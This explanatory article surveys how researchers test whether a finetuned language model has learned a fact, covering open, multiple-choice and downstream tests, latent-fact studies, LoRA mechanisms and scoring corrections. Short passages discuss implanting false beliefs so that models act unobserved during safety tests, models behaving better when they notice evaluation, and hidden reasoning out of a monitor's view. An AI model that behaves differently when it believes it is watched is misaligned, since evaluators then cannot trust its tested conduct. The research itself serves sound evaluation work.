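# Asking a finetuned model what it has learned, and testing whether it acts on it

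## What is the difference between asking a finetuned model and testing it?

Finetuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The first training, on a very large body of general text, gives the model its command of language and most of its information about the world. Finetuning then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it picks up a style, a skill or some new information. A hospital, for example, might finetune a model on the drug interactions that pharmacologists discovered last year. An evaluator can check whether the model has learned them in two ways. One is to ask the model about an interaction directly. The other is to set a task whose result depends on whether the model has learned the interaction, without mentioning the interaction. The two methods often agree. When they disagree, evaluators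 using different methods can reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

Finetuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a less demanding method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a correction to them. The correction to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. Because thin matrices hold few numbers, LoRA can cut the number of trainable weights for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. The AI company Thinking Machines found in *LoRA Without Regret* that LoRA performed much like full finetuning in most of the situations where developers train a finished model further. But Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025),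 in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, report that full finetuning memorises new facts much faster than LoRA, but with no consistent advantage in the model's ability to use them.

### Three tests of one fact

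A laboratory could finetune a model on a few thousand data sheets, lab notes and textbook pages in which tarvium, an invented metal, is solid in a warm room and melts when cooled below −20 °C. No real text describes tarvium, so the model can learn this only from finetuning.

The simplest test is to ask a question that calls for an **open answer**, which the model gives in its own words, without options to choose from. An example is "What happens to tarvium when you cool it?" If the model replies that tarvium melts, it can produce the fact, at least when the question is worded that way. But it may only have completed a sentence repeated a thousand times in training.

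A wrong answer to an open question can mean that the model lacks the fact, or only that the wording of the question kept the model from retrieving it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained tiny models on the capitals of fictional countries, always in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y." Given the opening of such a sentence, one model produced the right capital 99.5 percent of the time. Given the list item "- Capital of X:", it never did. A twin model, which had seen other capitals in five different phrasings before the same training, got 97.7 percent of the list items right. The researchers also took the first model's internal state just before it answered the sentence prompt and inserted it when the model was processing the list item. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3 percent, so the model had already learned the capitals. The effect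 is probably milder in large chat models, which have been trained on requests in many formats.

In a **multiple-choice test**, the model picks the right answer from a list that also contains wrong ones, called distractors. For example, tarvium melts when it is (a) heated, (b) cooled, (c) compressed, (d) struck, where the correct answer is (b). A pass means that the model can recognize the fact when it is shown. Blind guessing succeeds one time in four, and elimination does better if some distractors are implausible. But ordinary metals melt when heated, so a model with no information about tarvium would strongly favour (a), and reliably choosing (b) is stronger evidence than the one-in-four figure suggests. The appeal of (a) also makes a failure harder to interpret, because the model may not have learned the fact at all, or it may have learned it but associate melting more strongly with heat.

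A **downstream test** gives the model a task that is unlike its training data and doesn't ask for the fact, but whose right answer depends on it. For example, the evaluator might have the model write the control program for a machine that casts tarvium bars, which has to chill the crucible to melt the metal and warm the mould to set it, the reverse of how other metals are cast. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) finetuned a model to accept the false claim that cakes commonly bake at 450 °F, when the usual figure is 350 °F. They then ran several tests of this kind, including having it write code for a smart oven.

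A pass on the casting program is good evidence that the model used the fact. Other tasks are easier to pass by accident. When planning a shipment of tarvium to Canada in January, the model might recommend a container that guards against both heat and cold, but any cautious shipper would do the same for an unfamiliar material. Failures have more possible causes here than anywhere else. The model may lack the fact, have it but not use it, or be bad at writing control programs. To rule out the last cause, the evaluator can run a fact-in-prompt control, which means giving the original model the same task with the fact in its prompt.

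Multiple-choice answers can be marked mechanically, but open answers and control programs have to be read. When there are thousands of replies, the reader is usually an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the replies of the model under test. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used one to compare each reply with a reference answer, because exact text matching would mark down a correct answer in other words. Judges can be given different instructions, so two papers that each report a percentage of replies in line with an implanted fact can be counting rather different things. Slocum and colleagues had their judge decide whether a reply fitted the true or the false version of a fact, and they dropped ambiguous replies. On open questions about events after the model's training data ended, the finetuned model declined to answer about 20 percent of the time, against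 50 percent for the original model, and the scores cover only the remaining replies. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wanted a model to treat a false fact in its prompt as its own knowledge, so their judge failed any reply that acted on the fact but credited the prompt for it.

### Where the fact came from

A stated fact is one that appears explicitly in the training data, such as that tarvium melts when cooled. The facts that Dai and colleagues trained into their models are also stated facts, for instance that the protein MRE11 interacts with the protein ATRX.

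A latent fact never appears in the training data but follows from many examples taken together. The laboratory could finetune on thousands of readings, each giving the temperature of one tarvium sample and whether it was liquid, and none stating the rule. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) finetuned models in the same way on distances to an unnamed city, coin flips and the outputs of unnamed functions.

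False facts implanted on purpose are usually stated in the training documents too, but the model starts out believing the opposite. If the documents made the same claim about iron instead of tarvium, the model would have to give up something it had already learned, and the evaluator would count a false answer as a success. The common method for implanting false facts is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains the model on many generated documents that treat the claim as true.

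The remaining kind of fact is about the model itself. An evaluator could train a model to pick tarvium over steel in every design, using data that never mentions this preference, and then ask which metal it favours. The model's answer is a self-report. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives a real case: researchers trained a model to take risky options in financial decisions, with the word "risk" absent from the data, and the model then described itself as "risk-loving". A self-report is about the model's own behaviour, so the evaluator has to measure that behaviour before judging whether the report is correct. For a fact about tarvium, by contrast, behaviour such as the casting program is evidence of whether the model has learned the fact.

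Treutlein and colleagues used the term "reflection" for asking a model directly about a latent fact it has learned, either openly (write out the function) or by multiple choice (which of these functions is it?). A reflection score can therefore come from either format, and in one of their five tasks all the reflection questions were multiple-choice. The term causes some confusion because elsewhere in writing about language models it tends to mean that a model checks its own reasoning for errors. That meaning is closer to the self-critique Slocum and colleagues asked for when they had a model find the falsehoods in a passage built around its implanted claim. "Direct question" is a safer name for what Treutlein and colleagues did.

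### Reasoning that appears nowhere on the page

Many models write out their reasoning, called chain of thought, before they answer, and this changes what a downstream test measures. If the model first writes that tarvium melts on cooling and that the crucible therefore needs a refrigerator, the task becomes an open question followed by ordinary reasoning from what the model has already written. A model that writes the program immediately has to connect the fact to the task internally.

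Evans calls the second case out-of-context reasoning. The model reaches a conclusion that requires real reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't appear in the context, which is the text the model has before it. He gives the example of a two-step question: "Who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year that Taylor Swift was ..." A model told to answer immediately replies "Camilo José Cela". It needs Swift's year of birth, 1989, and the winner for that year, but it writes down neither. With a chain of thought, the same model would write out both facts before answering.

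Evans presumes that the model joins the two facts in its forward pass, the computation that produces each piece of text. He concedes that it is often unclear whether a model has reasoned or just memorised the answer, so researchers look for questions that people are unlikely to have written down before. With latent facts, part of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to fit thousands of examples. In finetuning experiments, the evidence also has to stay out of the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues showed their models none of the training examples at test time and allowed no chain of thought, so there was no written reasoning for a monitor to read.

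### When the answers and the work disagree

Combine the direct questions with the downstream test and four patterns are possible.

| Pattern | What the tarvium model does | What may lie behind it |
|---|---|---|
| States and uses | Answers that tarvium melts on cooling; its program chills the crucible | The fact works like ordinary knowledge, or the task was too close to the training documents |
| States but does not use | Answers that tarvium melts on cooling; its program heats the crucible | The model has stored the fact in a form that the task does not draw on, or the task is too hard |
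| Uses but does not state | Its program chills the crucible; asked about tarvium, it answers wrongly or professes ignorance | The question missed, training taught the model to withhold the fact, or it learned a habit with no sentence attached |
| Neither | Answers that tarvium melts on heating; its program heats the crucible | The model did not learn the fact, or both tests failed to reach it |

Finetuned models commonly state facts they learned in training but fail to use them, which Dai and colleagues call the Knowing–Using Gap. One of their models, Qwen-2.5-7B, recalled 99.6 percent of the biomedical facts it was finetuned on. It scored 12.4 percent on questions that required chaining two of those facts and 77.4 percent on questions that asked which item two facts had in common, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which task the evaluator chooses.

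In the table, "states" also covers two formats that can give different results: recalling an answer and choosing it from options. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared them on reversed questions, which give the second half of a fact and ask for the first. Nearly all the models recalled fewer facts when the questions were reversed, but when choosing from options they did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones.

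### What "knows" would have to mean

Whether the model that heats the crucible knows that tarvium melts on cooling depends on the definition of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) sets out five philosophical definitions and compares them with how language model researchers use the word. Those researchers often credit a model with a fact once it fills in one blank correctly, and by that standard our model knows. It doesn't know by the philosopher Crispin Sartwell's definition, under which knowledge is true belief and believing something includes believing what follows from it. It also doesn't know by the definition the paper takes from J. L. Austin, which requires knowledge to support correct predictions about relevant matters, roughly what a downstream test measures. In the paper's survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two professions preferred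 different definitions.

To measure whether a model knows a fact, Gekhman and colleagues collect correct and plausible wrong answers to a question and pair each correct answer with each wrong one. The model's knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs in which a score taken from the model is higher for the correct answer. For example, two correct phrasings and five wrong answers make ten pairs, and if the correct answer scores higher in eight of them, the model's knowledge is 0.8. The score may come from the probabilities of the model's output or from a simple classifier trained on its internal activations. In tests of three models on about 1,700 questions, the internal score showed more knowledge than any output-based score, by 40 percent on average. For 9 percent of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer once in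 1,000 attempts. These facts came from the models' original training, but a finetuned model could also fail to produce an answer that its internal score ranks first.

If a model chills the crucible but cannot explain why, it is unclear whether it knows the rule that tarvium melts when cooled. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule as a statement it can look up. It has tacit knowledge if it has no such statement but some internal structure corresponding to the rule causes its behaviour. It merely conforms to the rule if its behaviour happens to fit. For example, a network that sorts cats from dogs by their ears may fit a rule about pupils just as well. Similarly, the casting program fits both "tarvium melts when cooled" and "for tarvium, do the opposite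 of steel". More tasks can distinguish those two rules, but to show that either one is at work inside the model, someone has to intervene on its internals and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge and calls the evidence that some do preliminary. Sutradhar and Roger make a more modest claim, using "believes" to mean only that a model behaves as if it did.

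In the most ordinary case, the difference matters to people who finetune models to keep them up to date. Dai and colleagues' model would have got nearly full marks on a recall test, but a pharmacologist who needed it to connect two of its new facts would have got a wrong answer seven times out of eight. Auditors have the opposite worry. Treutlein and colleagues consider a developer who removes a dangerous fact from the training data but leaves hints scattered across other documents. If the model can piece the fact together and use it, its failure to state the fact when asked should give an auditor little reassurance.

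Some researchers implant false beliefs in models to make safety tests more realistic. A model that notices it is being evaluated may behave better than it otherwise would, so one remedy, as Sutradhar and Roger explain, is to make it believe that it is not being evaluated. If the model has only learned to say this, and still acts as though someone were checking, researchers can learn very little from its good behaviour about what it would do unobserved.

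## Do the tests agree when the model had to infer the fact?

A model can't state a latent fact by repeating a training sentence, because no training sentence contains it. One might expect a model that can still state the fact to be able to use it too. This was roughly true in *Connecting the Dots*, the founding study of latent facts, where finetuned models named a hidden city about as often as they picked out a dish that people eat there. The main exception was a set of biased coins, which GPT-4 bet on well but described badly. Much of that gap probably arose because the tests required different degrees of precision.

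The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Its results show that a language model can infer a fact from scattered evidence and report it, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model would succeed.

### Hidden values and lucky guesses

Each of the study's five tasks starts from a hidden value, z, such as the city that a code number stands for. One procedure uses z to generate training documents, and another uses it to generate test questions that look quite different. The test prompts contain no training documents and, with one exception in the functions task, the finetuning data contains no test questions. A model can therefore do well only if it learned z in training or would have given the right answer anyway.

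A model that has to guess a city may well guess Paris, and so be right by luck. Treutlein and colleagues measured how often such guesses succeed by asking the same question about the wrong variable. In the functions task, for instance, each of 19 functions has a meaningless name. Let p(i, j) be the probability that the model gives the definition of function i when the question contains the name of function j. The model's score is the average of p(i, i), and the baseline is the average of p(i, j) over randomly chosen names. A model that had learned the list of functions, but not which name belongs to which function, would get 1/19, or about 5 percent, on both. The baseline is therefore harder to beat than the score of an untrained model, which is close to zero because that model refuses most such questions. For multiple-choice questions about cities, where refusals are less of a problem, they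 used the untrained model as the baseline.

The model probably inferred z during finetuning, rather than memorising the training documents and working z out only when questioned. To check this, the researchers put between 10 and 200 training documents in the prompt of an unfinetuned GPT-3.5 and allowed it no chain of thought. It essentially failed on cities, coins and parity, and on the two function tasks it beat the baseline but did worse than the finetuned models. If GPT-3.5 can't infer the value from 200 documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so from memorised ones in a single forward pass.

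### A city known by its distances

In the Locations task, "City 50337" might stand for Paris, and four other numbers for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each training document gives the distance or compass direction between a numbered city and a known one. The known cities are all at least 2,000 km from the hidden city, because otherwise a model could place City 50337 by learning that it is next to Versailles. The researchers also shifted each distance by a random amount of up to 200 km and rounded it, so that it wouldn't match a figure from the model's original training. After about 5,000 documents per hidden city, GPT-3.5 could predict distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 km.

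When the researchers asked openly which city the number encoded, GPT-3.5 named the right one 56 percent of the time, not counting refusals. In the downstream test, the model had to choose a common dish in City 50337, which meant getting from the number to a country and from the country to a dish without writing down either step. It assigned 57 percent of its probability to the right dish, compared with 20 percent for a blind guess among five options.

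The wrong options came from neighbouring countries. For Paris, the model had to prefer boeuf bourguignon to beef Wellington, Dutch kaassoufflé, German Butterkuchen and Luxembourg's Gromperekichelcher. If the options are France and its neighbours, even an untrained model tends to pick France, because it lies in the middle of the others. The researchers therefore used Belgium's neighbours, which include France. They put the five options in all 120 possible orders, so a model that tended to answer "A" would gain no advantage. They also kept only dishes that GPT-3.5 could already match to the right country, so a wrong answer was unlikely to come from ignorance of the cuisine.

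The two scores are almost equal, but the tests measure slightly different things. A model that mistook Paris for another French city could still get the food question right by answering boeuf bourguignon, while the open question accepts only Paris. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. A model that makes this mistake fails the open question but could still pass the food test. Treutlein and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding only large, well-known cities, so the 56 percent applies to places that a model is already inclined to name. The similar averages also don't show whether the model passed both tests on the same cities.

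A standing instruction in both training and testing told the model that it worked for a GPS company that gives real cities code numbers, so the model didn't have to discover that there was a city to name. Its distance predictions also got worse for places less than 2,000 km from the hidden city, although a model that has identified the city as Paris should be able to predict those easily. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 had trouble producing distances outside the range it was trained on. If so, the model failed on a question very close to the training task for a reason unrelated to whether it had identified the city.

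### Functions it can define but hardly combine

The training documents in the Functions task are short Python programs. A program might import a function with a random name such as "rkadzu" and print its value at 19. The model has to supply the output, 6. From many such examples, it could infer that rkadzu divides by three and rounds down. The 19 functions include x + 14, x mod 2 and 3x + 2, and the model trained on 96,000 documents.

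GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition for most of the simple functions but struggled with ones that multiply and then add, like 3x + 2. The researchers ran the code it wrote to check the outputs. The model could also work backwards from an output to a possible input. Models often fail to recall a stated fact in reverse, but once this model had learned the function, it could probably use what it already knew about inverting simple arithmetic.

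GPT-3.5 did much worse at combining two hidden functions. For eight of the functions, the researchers trained the model on sums, differences and compositions as well as plain outputs, which is the exception to their rule against training on test formats. They tested it on the same kinds of combinations of the other eleven, leaving out the ones that return true or false. The baseline compared the model's output with the right answer for a different input. GPT-3.5 beat it by 20 percentage points on addition and subtraction, but by only 6 on composition, where one function's output becomes the other's input. Difficulty with arithmetic alone probably doesn't explain the weak composition score, since GPT-3.5 did better at composition with example pairs in its prompt than after finetuning.

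Even within the definition test, similar functions gave very different results. The model defined x − 1 correctly about 65 percent of the time, but its definitions of x + 5 showed no sign that it had learned the function. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so it could tell that the function adds a small number but could not state which one. Models in another experiment managed to define x + 883, so large numbers were not the obstacle. Treutlein and colleagues have no explanation for these differences and warn that results for single functions are noisy. Some failures were unrelated to mathematics. When a function's random name began with "py", the model sometimes printed the kind of text Python displays for a function object instead of a definition.

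### Without a name to attach the fact to

The model can attach its conclusions to the names City 50337 and rkadzu, but Mixture of Functions provides no such name. The researchers chose two functions out of five, say x − 1 and 3x, and each training document applied one of them to three numbers without indicating which. Given 19 as the first number, the model should answer 18 half the time and 57 the other half. The score is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. If the model answers 18 with probability 0.6 and 57 with probability 0.4, the distance is 0.1 and the score is 0.9.

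GPT-3.5 learned this task almost perfectly. Its reflection score was poor, although still above the baseline. The direct question listed the five functions and asked for all that could have been in use. Only the exact pair counted as correct, so a model that identified one function but confused the other got no credit. GPT-3.5 also beat its baselines at giving the number of functions and the largest or smallest possible output for a given input.

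The near-perfect score is for the training task itself, and a model can do what it practised without being able to use what it learned anywhere else. The score therefore doesn't show that the model uses a fact it can't state. The relevant comparison is between the direct question and the questions about possible outputs. GPT-3.5 scored above baseline on both, though its results varied a good deal between runs and wordings.

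Finetuning can also damage the ability that a downstream test relies on. In Parity Learning, eight names each stand for 0 or 1, and each training document gives only whether a sum of four to six of them is odd or even. GPT-3.5 gave 80 percent of its probability to the correct values when asked for them. But every answer in its 32,000 training documents was a 0 or a 1, and the finetuned model often replied with a digit when the question called for "True" or "False". This pushed its score below chance on some tests. For four of the downstream tests, the researchers put worked examples with other variables in the prompt to restore the lost skill. They also ran the task on two sizes of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, and which size did better depended on the test. The version with 8 billion weights was better at stating the values, while the one with 70 billion was better at inserting them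 into text and at following a program that branches on them.

### The coin that GPT-4 could bet on but not describe

The results of direct and downstream tests differed most in the Coins task. The task has four coins with names like KLS. Two are fair, one favours heads and one favours tails to the same degree. The favoured side had a probability of 0.7 in half of the finetuning runs and 0.8 in the other half. Each training document contains the result of a single flip, presented indirectly in one of 15 formats, such as a program that prints "success" if the flip matches a bet. Telling a 0.7 coin from a 0.8 coin with 90 percent reliability takes at least 122 flips, and the models trained for four epochs on 1,500 documents per coin.

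The researchers finetuned 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and eight of GPT-4.

| Test | What the model must get right | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the coin as a Python class | Probability of heads, to within 0.1 | Above baseline but low | Above baseline but low |
| Choose whether 70 or 80 heads in 100 flips is more likely | Exact bias | Above baseline but low | Above baseline but low |
| Choose whether the coin is more or less likely to land heads | Direction | Above baseline | Good |
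| Bet 25 or 75 on heads | Direction | Above baseline | Good |
| Pick the best of four coins for landing heads | Direction | Above baseline | Good |
| Choose whether the coin is biased or fair | Whether there is a bias | No better than baseline | Good |

GPT-4 bet on the right side of the coin and answered well when asked whether it was more or less likely to land heads, but it failed when asked for the exact bias. The paper reserves "reflection" for questions about the exact bias, but asking which side is more likely is also a direct question about what the model learned. The results therefore don't show that GPT-4 had learned the bias but couldn't report it, since it could report the direction and got only the size wrong.

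Betting on heads is worthwhile whenever heads comes up more than half the time, so a model that mistook a coin with a 0.7 probability of heads for a 0.99 coin would still bet perfectly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did exaggerate the coins' biases. On the training task itself, every model gave a 0.8 coin a probability of heads above 0.9. The average estimate was roughly 0.97 for a 0.8 coin and 0.82 for a 0.7 coin. The reason is unclear, but Treutlein and colleagues suspect either the human-feedback training that produces chat models, which tends to reduce a spread of answers to one, or some undisclosed step in OpenAI's finetuning service.

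A model that reported exactly what it had learned would fail the reflection tests. Asked to choose between 70 and 80 heads, it would answer 80 for both kinds of coin, as all the actual models preferred to do, since 82 and 97 are both closer to 80. In the Python class, the accurate model would give 0.82 for the 0.7 coin and 0.97 for the 0.8 coin, both outside the permitted margin of 0.1. The actual models' answers also contained more information than their scores suggest. Models trained on the stronger bias preferred 80 more strongly, and from this alone the researchers could tell which bias a model had trained on in 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 runs and all eight GPT-4 runs.

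A natural check is to mark the answers again, counting the learned bias as correct. If the models were reporting what they had learned, their scores should rise. GPT-4's score on the Python class rose, but GPT-3.5's fell, and the multiple-choice scores did not change. The researchers call the result inconclusive. The models may still know the bias without being able to say it, but the original scores are now weak evidence for this.

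GPT-3.5's failure to tell biased coins from fair ones is harder to explain this way. An exaggerated bias should have made the question easier, and the same models did better than chance at betting on the right side. This may be a case of using a fact without being able to state it. GPT-4 was trained on the same flips and predicted them no better, but it answered the question well, so the training data doesn't explain GPT-3.5's failure. Treutlein and colleagues attribute part of the difference to GPT-4's better general reasoning.

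A matching downstream test would be a bet that depends on the exact probability of heads. If heads wins one dollar and tails loses three, the bet breaks even at a probability of 0.75, so a player should take it on a 0.8 coin and refuse it on a 0.7 coin. The study had no such bet, and it wouldn't have distinguished the two coins anyway, because the exaggerated probabilities for both were above 0.75.

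### Why the answers tend to move together

It's not obvious why training on distances and directions should let a model answer questions about food. OpenAI's models are closed, so Treutlein and colleagues could not examine their internals. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) reran Locations and Functions on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They found a possible explanation in how LoRA had changed the model.

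LoRA adds a correction, BA, to a layer's weight matrix, which changes the layer's output by BAx for an input x. In principle, this change can be different for every input. The researchers trained LoRA on a single layer and recorded the change at 20 tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text) of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about Nelson chasing the French fleet. They compared the 40 vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. For almost every pair, the absolute value was close to 1, so the LoRA layer was adding a multiple of roughly the same vector whether the text was about the training task or about Nelson.

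A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations. Wang and colleagues extracted one from the LoRA layer and found that it could also make the model pass the tests on the hidden function, though less reliably than LoRA itself. They also trained a steering vector directly, without LoRA, adding it only at the codename. This did as well as or better than LoRA on the hidden city and the hidden functions.

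They hypothesize that the model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, for example, which it uses to name the city, place it in a country and recall its food. Finetuning finds a vector that makes the model process the codename as it would process "Tokyo". Direct and downstream answers then depend on the same representation, so if the vector leads to the right one, the model should pass both tests. If it leads to Istanbul instead of Ankara, the model will name the wrong city but choose a dish eaten in both. The hypothesis may also help explain the poor results on composition, since a vector can only give the model access to operations it can already carry out, and GPT-3.5 may not have been able to chain two functions in one forward pass.

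Wang and colleagues call the hypothesis fuzzy, and some of their results don't fit it well. An obvious way to build the vector by hand is to subtract the model's activations for the codename from those for "London". This works well in early layers, but the vectors learned in training had little similarity to the handmade one. In the functions task, vectors from training runs with different random seeds also had little similarity to one another. When the researchers translated the Tokyo vector into the words it most strongly promoted, they got fragments with no visible connection to Tokyo. Many different vectors can therefore work, but it has not yet been shown that they all lead to the same representation. The researchers did not rerun Mixture of Functions, which has no codename to add a vector to.

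The results depended heavily on the finetuning method. Gemma had almost no success on the out-of-context tests for either task when finetuned with LoRA on all layers, the more usual choice. LoRA on one well-chosen layer worked, probably because it allowed less overfitting. For Tokyo, only layers 14 to 16 gave notable results. An evaluator who had tried only the usual method would have concluded that Gemma 3 12B cannot infer latent facts.

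Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues use a related method on stated facts in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They train only the embeddings of new tokens, the vectors that represent them when they enter the model, on statements such as a < b and b < c. They then test the model on unseen tasks, such as whether a < c. Because nothing else in the model changes, anything it has learned about a, b and c must be in those vectors.

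If the hypothesis is right, a model should have more trouble with a fact about something it has no representation of. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested such a case with small models trained from scratch. The models learned seven geometric tasks on 5,075 real cities, including finding distances and angles and deciding whether two lines between cities cross. They saw only code numbers and answers, never coordinates. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and finetuned a model on a single task that included them. A model finetuned on angles could use the new cities in all the tasks, but one finetuned on distances could use them only for distances. Finetuning on distances together with another task gave worse results than finetuning on the better of the two alone.

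Park also trained a linear probe to read the coordinates of 4,000 ordinary cities from the model's activations, then applied it to the cities of Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the finetuning included distances as when it did not. A model that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed those cities as accurately as any others, so the mid-ocean location did not cause the errors.

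This looks like the opposite of the result in Locations, where training on distances and compass directions let GPT-3.5 answer questions about countries and food, but the tasks differed. GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and only had to connect it to a number, whereas Park's models had to incorporate new places. About half of the Locations documents gave directions, so distances alone may not explain the result. Park adds that the findings are correlational and come from small models, and it is unclear how far they apply to large ones.

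Agreement between the tests doesn't show that the model inferred the right thing. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that correct generalisation from new facts and hallucination after finetuning come from the same mechanism, in which the model draws conclusions by associating concepts. If training has tied a codename to the wrong city, the model could consistently give that city's name, country and food.

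There has been little other follow-up. A reading list Evans published in March 2026 has four papers on this kind of inference: *Connecting the Dots*, the paper by Wang and colleagues, and two about behaviours and personas that models pick up in finetuning. The evidence that direct and downstream tests agree on latent facts therefore comes mostly from two superseded OpenAI models, with some from Llama 3 on one task and Gemma 3 on two.

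### Working back from behaviour to a name

In the tasks above, the model infers a rule from many observations. Abduction is inferring the most plausible explanation for an observation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model can do this when the possible explanations appear only in its training data.

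Researchers finetuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data included 300 questions and answers about each chatbot, none of which showed the behaviour. The researchers then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were, for example, in German, and asked for its name and how it behaves. To answer "Pangolin", the model has to recognise the behaviour and connect it to a description it read in training.

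After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time. As with the city names, this figure needs a baseline. GPT-4o already gave that name 49 percent of the time when it saw no replies, so the German replies added about 35 points. With Axolotl, GPT-4o gave the correct name less often after seeing vowel-heavy replies than before. Neither the Albatross results nor those for GPT-4o mini supported abduction. The models described the behaviour correctly more often than they gave the right name, perhaps because the replies they had to describe were in the prompt.

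A second experiment added examples of the behaviour to the training data. Imran and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies in which the share of words beginning with a vowel rose from 30–40 percent in the first round to over 90 percent in the last. A model that had already trained on the chatbot descriptions learned the habit faster. Half of its words began with a vowel after four rounds, while a model without the descriptions reached that level only after seven.

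The model called itself Axolotl more often until the second round. After that, the share of replies in which it did so fell, apart from a jump in the fifth round, and from the sixth round on it was lower than before the vowel training began. Meanwhile, the model's habit of starting words with vowels kept getting stronger. If the descriptions helped because the model had worked out that it was supposed to be Axolotl, one would expect it to give that name more and more often too. An evaluator who asked for the name would have concluded that the model was losing the persona, even though counting vowels would have suggested the opposite. The vowel habit can't have prevented the model from giving the name, since every word of "I am Axolotl" begins with a vowel.

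Imran and colleagues suggest that the model may have been forgetting the descriptions as it trained on newer data, a common effect in finetuning. The vowel habit would survive because the model practised it in each new round. But the comparison model had not trained on any chatbot descriptions, so the head start could also come from training on many sentences about words that begin with vowels, without any inference about who "Axolotl" was. A comparison model trained on the same descriptions, but with a different chatbot's name for each behaviour or with no name, would help separate the effect of inference from the effect of those sentences.

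## What does a multiple-choice answer show that an open answer does not?

Choosing the right option from a list is usually easier than producing the answer, so a model can pass a multiple-choice test on a fact that it never states in its own words. It may have learned the fact too weakly to produce it. It may also have guessed, preferred the first option on the list, or rejected the other options because they seemed implausible. An evaluator has to rule out the last three explanations before counting the pass as evidence of learning.

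### Replies, letters and strings

To score an open question, the evaluator samples one or more replies and has a judge compare them with the right answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, for example, used eight replies per question and counted the question as answered if more than half of the gradable replies were right.

In a multiple-choice test, the model doesn't have to write anything. The evaluator can list the options as A to D and take the letter to which the model gives the highest probability. Or the evaluator can leave the list out and compute how likely the model would be to write each answer in full, which researchers call cloze scoring. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, define the score of an answer a to a question x as the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

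ℓ(a) = Σ log P(aⱼ | x, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

Cloze scoring leaves the alternatives out of the prompt, so their order can't matter. But each extra token lowers an answer's summed log-probability, which favors "cooled" over "cooled below −20 °C". Dividing the sum by the number of characters in the answer reduces this problem.

Famous answers also have an advantage. Suppose the training documents put the only tarvium mine in Kiruna, a small Swedish town. Asked where the mine is, the model might give "London" a probability of 2 percent and "Kiruna" 1 percent, so London scores higher. Given only "Answer:" without the question, it might give London 4 percent and Kiruna 0.01 percent. The question therefore halves London's probability and multiplies Kiruna's by 100. Subtracting log P(a), the answer's log-probability without the question, corrects for this, and Kiruna then scores higher. If the documents had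 put the mine in London, the uncorrected score would give the model credit for a fact it might not have learned.

Scoring decisions like these can change which model looks better. Qian and colleagues scored six small Norwegian models in two defensible ways, one using cloze scoring and the other using letters. The two methods also normalised and averaged the results differently, and they ranked the models in largely opposite orders. In the wider comparison, cloze scoring was more reliable for small models, while letters became competitive for larger ones. A small model may therefore fail a lettered test only because it is bad at matching answers to letters.

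### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model has learned a share c of the facts and guesses blindly among k options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is p = c + (1 − c)/k. Solving for c gives the usual correction for guessing:

c = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A model that gets 60 percent on questions with five options has a score, corrected for guessing, of (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5. A model that gets 75 percent on questions with two options has a corrected score of (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5. The raw scores are 15 points apart, but we would expect either one from a model that had learned half of the facts and guessed on the rest. In the hidden-city experiment, the score of 57 percent for choosing a local dish from five options becomes 46 percent after correction, somewhat below the 56 percent for naming the city.

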